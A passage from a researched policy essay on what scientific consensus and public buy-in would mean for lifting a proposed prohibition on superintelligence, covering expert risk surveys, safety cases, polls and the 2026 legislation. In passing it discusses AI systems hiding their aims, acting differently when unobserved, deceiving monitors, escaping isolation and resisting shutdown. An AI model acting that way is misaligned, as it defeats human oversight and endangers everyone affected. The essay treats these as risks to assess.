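| Median risk of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Neither round included the Statement's question of whether the people who build superintelligence will do it safely and controllably. A researcher who answered 10% may have had a reckless race in mind, and might give a much lower figure for a careful project. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with a consensus that development will be safe. In the latest round, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

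Researchers also disagree about whether AI will be a disaster. In 2023, the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). They disagree about the best pace of development too. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace, and 34% chose slower.

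Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest round did not reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is better evidence that respondents had similar backgrounds to the people invited than that they held similar views. In the latest round, roughly 760 people gave a risk of at least 10%. That is about 4% of the 19,874 addresses invited, and the views of most of the others are unknown.

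Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date by which they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers to the risk question seem to depend less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of it produced similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

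The choice of whom to ask may matter most. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question, and their median was 25%. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% before the speakers began. Some company researchers are also very worried. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in an interview covered by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade Research,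 the nonprofit that filmed the interview, says its interviewees are not representative. A government that wanted a particular answer could probably get it by choosing which of these groups to survey.

### Why experts disagree

Some researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments about existential risk from AI. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. One treats AI as a tool people can control, the other as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Teaching experts these ideas might therefore bring their opinions closer together, but the concern could come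 first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Where researchers work also affects what they expect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) suggests that university researchers are more sceptical because they became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad reputation. Company researchers can see unpublished results, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress.

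Experts also have different harms in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that a panel of more than 270 experts, probably the same group, saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if AI safeguards did not improve. But the panel counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The panel's 10% estimate should therefore not be read as agreement with the 10% from AI Impacts.

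Experts may not even share a definition of superintelligence. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 6% said that it already existed. That is only about six people in a small sample, but scientists can't properly agree that superintelligence is safe while they disagree about whether it already exists.

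Language models' estimates of extinction risk vary much less than experts' estimates do. When researchers asked models for theirs, the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent. A panel that relied on AI advisers could easily mistake their agreement for a scientific consensus.

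### Who could issue a finding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing AI has to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries nominated advisers. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers manage them, but doesn't recommend policies. Where scientists disagree, as they do about the likelihood of losing control of AI, it describes the disagreement without trying to settle it. The report would help establish whether a consensus existed, but nobody has asked Bengio's team to certify that a project is safe. A company that failed the test would also certainly object that Bengio signed the 2025 Statement.

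The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they publish an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which under the founding resolution should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Their remit covers only non-military AI, so they could not assess a military superintelligence project, which outsiders would have particular reason to worry about.

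A finding from either group, like the statements from the international summits on human gene editing, would bind nobody unless a law or treaty gave it force. That law or treaty would have to include a voting rule. At the IPCC, government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives the summary authority but lets one government weaken a sentence it dislikes. Under a similar rule, the United States and China could each block a finding that the other's superintelligence project was safe. Governments would have more trouble blocking a panel of independent scientists that decided by vote, but they could also ignore its conclusions more easily.

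### What a safety case would have to show

Such a panel would need something specific to assess. In several dangerous industries, operators must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a general claim, such as that the crew could survive a gas explosion, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test, a calculation or a record of past use. A regulator then checks the argument for gaps.

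Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments for AI safety cases in 2024. A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to support today, because evaluators can test whether a model is able to do something dangerous. But it would fail for superintelligence, which would by definition outperform people at planning, persuasion and hacking. Safeguards built by people would be less reliable against a system better than its guards at finding weaknesses, and an AI adviser clever enough to judge it would need a safety case of its own. Most of the weight would therefore fall on the claim that the system would not try, and the safety case would have to show that:

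- training gave the system the aims its makers intended, instead of other aims that happen to produce good behaviour in tests;
- it behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is watching;
- its aims survive new situations, further training and any changes it makes to itself or its successors;
- people can correct it or shut it down, and it will not work to prevent them;
- nobody can steal it, and its owners cannot use it to seize power;
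- the company will follow its own safety plan even when money is short and a rival is a month ahead.

The Statement's "will be done" wording requires the last item, which no test of the system alone could establish. Nobody can currently establish the first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, but many of their opponents would concede this point.

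A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. The official review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. A company that had spent billions of dollars on superintelligence would be tempted to make the same mistake, so someone outside it would have to test its safety case.

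### A one-in-a-million standard

British safety regulators have long treated a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. If society accepted the same yearly risk of superintelligence killing all 8.3 billion people, that would amount to an average of 8,300 deaths a year and about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction over a century. If the median expert answer of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey described a risk spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.1% a year, a thousand times the one-in-a-million limit.

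A developer could try to support the figure in three ways.

One kind of evidence is a track record, which a system nobody has built does not have. If a system runs for n years without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the risk p. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in a million would therefore take about three million years of safe operation. Running a thousand copies at once would not shorten this by much, because the copies would share the same flaws.

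Another approach is to combine safeguards. Suppose a developer trains the system to behave well, has a monitor watch it, and isolates its computers from the outside world. If each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Testers could support each 1% figure with about 300 trials and no failures. But if there is even one chance in a thousand that a single cause defeats all three, the total risk is at least one in a thousand. For example, a system clever enough to deceive the monitor might also persuade an employee to connect it to the internet.

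The developer could also rely on theory. Suppose a mathematical argument puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the real risk is 10% a year. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand (1% of 10%), and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. To bring that part of the risk down to one in a million, reviewers would have to be 99.999% sure that the argument was sound.

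Physicists have sometimes ruled out a catastrophe by calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Both predictions started from a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a system's aims.

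No one can now describe evidence that would support a one-in-a-million figure for a superintelligence that does not yet exist. A panel might honestly make a weaker claim, such as that hundreds of capable people had spent years trying to break the safety case and failed. Whoever writes the law will have to decide whether this is enough. They could set a looser limit, such as one in a thousand, but they would have to defend it to people who expect far less risk from nuclear power. Scher and colleagues observe that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely than an extinction with a 10% probability, and that would kill millions of times fewer people.

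### Can anyone show safety without building it?

Critics can object that this makes the first condition impossible to meet, because only building a superintelligence would produce convincing evidence about it. The usual reply is that evidence can accumulate in stages. Before each modest increase in capability, a developer would publish predictions of how the next system will behave, and independent evaluators would check them. Researchers can also train a weaker model to conceal an aim and see whether another team finds it. If the predictions kept coming true and the teams kept finding the concealed aims, scientists would have good reason to trust the methods.

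These grounds are weakest for the final step. A system that could not overpower people has little to gain by openly defying them, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once it could. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. A team that has learned to find aims people planted in a weak model may still miss aims that a much stronger system has hidden.

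Gathering evidence in stages also requires someone to build increasingly capable systems. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt AI progress before AGI that could automate AI research, so scientists would have to study fairly weak systems for the length of the halt, "potentially decades". A prohibition that started closer to superintelligence would allow better evidence, but it would leave less margin for error if a system proved more capable than its makers expected.

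The objection is right that scientists can't demonstrate the safety of superintelligence in advance with the confidence people expect of an aircraft. That doesn't justify companies building it, since they couldn't know it was safe either. Staged evidence could still greatly reduce the uncertainty, and it could show that a method fails before anyone relies on it. Whether this evidence could ever justify lifting the prohibition depends on how much remaining uncertainty people will accept.

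### Who gets a veto?

Another objection is that a consensus rule lets a minority of scientists block superintelligence forever. This would be true if the rule required unanimity, because some researchers think no method will ever be good enough. The obvious remedy is to require a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters.

The latest AI Impacts answers show that a finding of consensus would depend heavily on how much risk counts as safe and what share of researchers must agree. Suppose researchers count as agreeing that AI is safe if they put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment below a set limit. With a limit of 10%, 49% agree, just short of a majority. With a limit of 25%, 74% agree, which meets a two-thirds rule but narrowly misses a three-quarters rule. A government could therefore announce a two-thirds consensus on safety among people who, on average, put the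 chance of disaster at 18%. A supermajority rule prevents a few holdouts from blocking a decision, but it is of little use unless the law also defines how much risk counts as safe.

It would be reasonable to require dissenters to say what would change their minds. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She was criticising predictions of extinction, but the same objection applies to a sceptic who would reject any evidence of safety. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a group who were all sceptical but still drew up a spreadsheet of conditions over two sessions. One condition was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity, which is a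 demanding standard but gives researchers something to work towards.

Researchers' financial interests are harder to deal with. Company researchers may own shares that would rise in value if the prohibition ended, while safety researchers depend on funders who think AI is dangerous. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, which may well be wise but would also create jobs for AI researchers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would exclude many of the people who best understand the newest systems. A panel could take evidence from them and leave the vote to statisticians, security specialists and engineers from other industries, though these voters would still rely partly on the insiders' account of the technology.

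Review dates would also help, because a panel that had to reconsider the question every two years and publish its reasons could not leave a prohibition in place merely because nobody had looked again. Expert opinion can change substantially in two years. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 to 2042. But the median estimate of extinction risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, so recent reviews would have made the prohibition harder to lift.

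A review date requires the panel to reconsider the prohibition, but not to lift it. Lawmakers could instead let the prohibition expire unless the panel renewed it, but critics would then have to prove danger every few years, and the Statement puts the burden of proof on developers. If a quarter of the field still thinks the chance of catastrophe is at least one in four, there is no broad consensus on safety, and a rule that ignored those researchers would be hard to reconcile with the Statement. Supermajority rules and review dates can prevent a few holdouts or inertia from blocking approval, but they can't and shouldn't override widespread doubt.

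Even if scientists agreed, they could answer only part of the question. They can estimate, for example, that a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, but they have no special authority to decide whether cures for most diseases would be worth that risk, or whether people want to live alongside machines that outthink them.

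## What would count as public consent, and what does the public say now?

The 2025 Statement leaves those judgements to the public through its second condition, "strong public buy-in". A government could gauge buy-in through opinion polls, treat an election as a mandate, ask its legislature, hold a referendum or convene a citizens' assembly.

### Ways of giving consent

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to find out what people want. A pollster can estimate the views of a country from one or two thousand people, including some who never vote. But a poll can't authorise anything. Respondents answer in seconds, know that their answers won't decide anything, and choose among options someone else wrote. Polls are therefore more useful for showing that the public hasn't consented than as a way for it to consent.

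An election gives the winners legal power, but people choose a candidate for many reasons. Unless superintelligence dominated a campaign, nobody could tell whether the voters had agreed to build it. A legislative vote can produce a binding law on superintelligence alone, and legislators have the time and staff to study it. But they may follow donors or party leaders against the wishes of the people who elected them.

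A referendum is closest to the ordinary meaning of public buy-in, because everyone answers the same question and the result can bind the government. But the result depends heavily on who writes the question and who pays for the campaign, and the United States has no procedure for a national referendum. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lottery. The members hear evidence from several sides and discuss it for days or weeks before making recommendations. They learn far more than most voters do, but the rest of the country has not authorised them to accept a risk on its behalf. Ireland combined the two methods when an assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion and voters then removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

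All of these normally cover only one country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so Congress could permit an American company to build superintelligence while the other 96% had no say in a risk they would share. A treaty would bring in other governments, including those of countries that build no advanced AI. Some of those governments don't answer to their own people, though, and in the UN General Assembly Tuvalu has the same vote as India. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change had 100 members, chosen by lottery from around the world. A similar body could advise on superintelligence, but no government would have to follow its advice.

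If consent means permission to expose people to a grave risk, a single national vote is not enough, and a poll is far from enough. Keeping a prohibition in place requires less, because people who have not been asked have not agreed to the risk.

### The October 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the Statement. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read descriptions of expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which greatly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The second description is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence.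 Respondents also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
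| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two answers for superhuman AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also reports that only 5% wanted either technology developed "as quickly as possible", which it describes as support for fast, unregulated development.

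The campaigners stretched both numbers. Hardin's press release presented the 64% as people who wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but nearly half of them wanted superhuman AI never to exist. Max Tegmark said in the same release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone outside the 5%, including people content with normal business development and people with no clear view.

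Taken at face value, the answers also show that the public buy-in condition could be hard to meet. If researchers confirmed that superintelligence was safe and all of the 34% then accepted it, they and the 16% who already accept development under present conditions would make up half the country. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would bring the total to 66%, just short of two thirds. The 30% who answered "never" did not ask for evidence of safety, though they might change their minds too.

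The 5% figure comes from a question that made people choose between approaches. Separate questions in the same poll let people support several at once. On those questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Yet 39% of daily AI users and 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An even larger share of those AI workers supported heavy regulation, so some of them must have supported both.

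### How wording moves the answer

The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for it in June 2026 and asked about a ban in more than one way. Two polls from September 2026 covered similar policies. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a proposed federal bill that would ban superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The news outlet Politico ran the other poll (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

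| What people had to choose between | For the restriction | Against it | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Agreeing or disagreeing that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
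| Supporting or opposing a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams |
| Pausing more advanced models, or continuing to develop them | 48% | 31% | Politico, in Common Dreams |

Support for a ban fell by 42 points once voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Most people who chose the ban in the first pairing apparently objected to having no rules. This seriously weakens any claim, based on a single poll, that Americans want prohibition. But it doesn't refute the October 2025 result, because the ban in those pairings would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, not only superintelligence. A voter could consistently want safety standards for the next chatbot and a ban on superintelligence.

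The 82% figure comes closest to the Statement's demand but is also the easiest to get, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. Campaigners sponsored the polls with the largest majorities, although the AI Policy Institute also published the result that is worst for supporters of a ban. The choice of question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the sponsor.

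Even polls with nearly identical questions produce different results. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 57% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Some of the gap comes from people with no opinion. Blue Rose recorded 15% as unsure, and without them its figure would be 67%.

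The wording of poll questions matters more when the subject is extinction. In the Politico poll, 63% said AI could destroy humanity one day. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked how large the risk is, 33% called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Pollsters with no stake in a prohibition find similar public concern about AI, though they rarely ask about superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that views of AI and its speed tilted negative, even among younger adults. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Only 27% told Gallup (2026) that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly.

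There is less evidence from other countries. In January 2025 YouGov asked British adults about superintelligence for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Pew surveyed 25 countries that spring about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. An American majority for prohibition would therefore be a poor guide to what the rest of the world would accept, and countries that build no AI might lose more by going without its benefits.

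### Do people change their minds when they hear about China or lost benefits?

In a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The pollsters then presented the usual argument against holding back, that China will build superintelligence first, in five different ways, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. More recent polls had similar results. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

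But wanting caution is different from wanting prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development altogether. Public First (2025) found Americans torn over whether slowing AI development was possible. Someone who wants the United States to lead carefully could hold all of these views. None of these results directly shows whether that person would still support a prohibition that China had refused to join.

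Hearing about lost benefits seems to affect people's views less than one might expect. In the October 2025 poll, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Most respondents still wanted to wait or never to build it. But they were only rating a list of benefits, and it is easy to agree that a cure would be good. A tougher test would be to ask them again after explaining that a sick relative might die because of a ten-year delay, which is roughly Bostrom's argument.

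People also have real opinions about AI, which hold fairly steady over time but are not fixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a panel of US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. The centre also compared each person's two answers about AI's likely effect on the country. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second, and 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order from most hopeful to most fearful.

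Few people vote on their views about AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, after which opinion could move quickly. A politician can safely ignore a large majority that cares so little, and a company could reasonably doubt that the majority's support for a prohibition would last through a long campaign.

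### What people say after hearing both sides

Deliberative exercises give people information and arguments before asking what they think. Nobody seems to have run a large one on whether to build superintelligence, and the closest examples are about ordinary AI.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes the University of Maryland's "policymaking simulations," in which respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, judge arguments for and against it, and then recommend what their elected officials should do. The university's Program for Public Consultation put 1,202 adults through one in July and August 2025. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before they could make decisions about matters such as hiring or health care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against these rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation.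 Respondents were still more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation by the end. RCR Wireless' *support for AI regulation crosses party lines* reported that they worried about China overtaking the United States, but worried more about dealing with harms only after they had happened.

This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, because people kept their preference after hearing good arguments against it. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* describes later surveys by the same researchers in competitive states and districts, which found large majorities in both parties for an international treaty regulating large-scale AI. But regulating AI is much easier to support than banning superintelligence, and participants read the arguments alone for twenty minutes rather than debating them with strangers for a weekend.

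The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an exercise with more discussion. In October 2025 the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups who did not take part. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so the results don't show what they would think of superintelligence. But the same design would be easy to use for that question, and the control groups would help organisers see whether opinions changed because of the discussion or because of that month's news.

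### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. In local votes that day, 40 of 41 measures across ten states went in favour of new limits or requirements on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. The industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so campaign spending doesn't easily explain the results.

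These votes are good evidence that people want a say over the AI industry's buildings, but weak evidence about superintelligence. The measures concerned local costs, and a voter worried about those might not object to a superintelligence trained in another state. The most common kind of measure capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some measures lasted only 180 days. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up data centres and utility bills. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, said in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that the main worries in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, were electric bills and a vulnerable grid.

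The Annenberg panel supports this reading. Between its two surveys, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country barely changed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. described this contrast as the most striking result. If people opposed data centres mainly because they feared AI, that fear would probably have risen along with the opposition.

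The local measures also drew few voters. About 266,000 people voted on them, 77% for restrictions, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms.

The congressional results are harder to interpret. Slade and colleagues, who write for a pro-labour outlet, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported that Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The new Congress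 has a mandate to act on data centres but not to prohibit superintelligence, and companies can't claim that voters approved of building it.

One local measure does resemble the public buy-in condition. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in a Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. A national law could likewise require a public vote to lift a prohibition on superintelligence, so that neither a regulator nor a later legislature could lift it alone.

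### Can the public judge a technical question?

Most people can't assess a safety case for an AI system, and critics conclude that the public should not decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. Supporters of a public decision reply that consent is about which risks to accept. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it, and a town's residents can reject a chemical plant without knowing chemistry.

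I think the reply is correct, but it depends on somebody being able to tell the public how large the risk is. If one surgeon puts a patient's chance of death at 1% and another puts it at 50%, the patient can still refuse the operation but can hardly give informed consent. AI researchers disagree by at least that much. A public vote to allow superintelligence would therefore mean little until the scientific-consensus condition was met, or scientists had at least narrowed their differences. Voters need less information to refuse, since some objections don't depend on safety.

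There is some evidence on whether better-informed people would decide differently. The October 2025 poll tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was confirmed safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test is slightly circular, because it asked whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who already feared AI were more likely to answer these questions correctly. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge were more favorable to development, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

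Using AI changes what people expect from it more than whether they want it regulated. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate it. If people wanted rules mainly because they were unfamiliar with AI, the gap on regulation should be much wider than 8 points.

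Many people are willing to leave part of the decision to experts. When the October 2025 pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top answers were international scientific organisations and national regulators, and technology companies came fourth. A legislature could respect this preference by letting scientists rule on safety while keeping the final decision for itself or the voters.

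### If AI systems shape opinion

Public consent would be worth much less if AI systems had persuaded people to give it. Many people already ask chatbots about politics, and the companies that run those chatbots would profit from a vote to allow superintelligence. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, which found that conversations with AI models could change political opinions. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

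Persuasion alone doesn't invalidate consent. Newspapers, preachers and advertisers have always influenced voters, and a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has fully consented. Consent becomes doubtful when the persuader deceives people, or when one side can hold millions of private conversations that its opponents can't hear or answer. A government could require companies to disclose how their chatbots discuss whether to build superintelligence, and to let independent auditors test the chatbots. It could also hold two votes a year apart, after assemblies where people hear the arguments from other people.

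These measures might be enough for present chatbots. They would be much weaker against a system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and a developer close to superintelligence might have one. This is a strong reason to ask people early, while they can still reason about the choice mostly among themselves, and to be suspicious of a sudden later swing towards approval. But this suspicion needs limits. Campaigners for a ban can use persuasive AI too, and if officials dismissed every change of mind as manipulation, the public could never lift the ban.

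## How have lawmakers tried to write a prohibition into law?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed bills to prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsored the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. AI company employees and the head of Anthropic instead want a law that slows AI development without prohibiting superintelligence.

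### What the American bill would forbid

Bernie Sanders introduced his Senate bill to ban superintelligence, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gave the date as 3 September, but Sanders only announced the bill that day. His Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

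The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks, which is why press accounts of it differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined it as any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before its introduction, also reported "exceeds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which ran in the Los Angeles Times.

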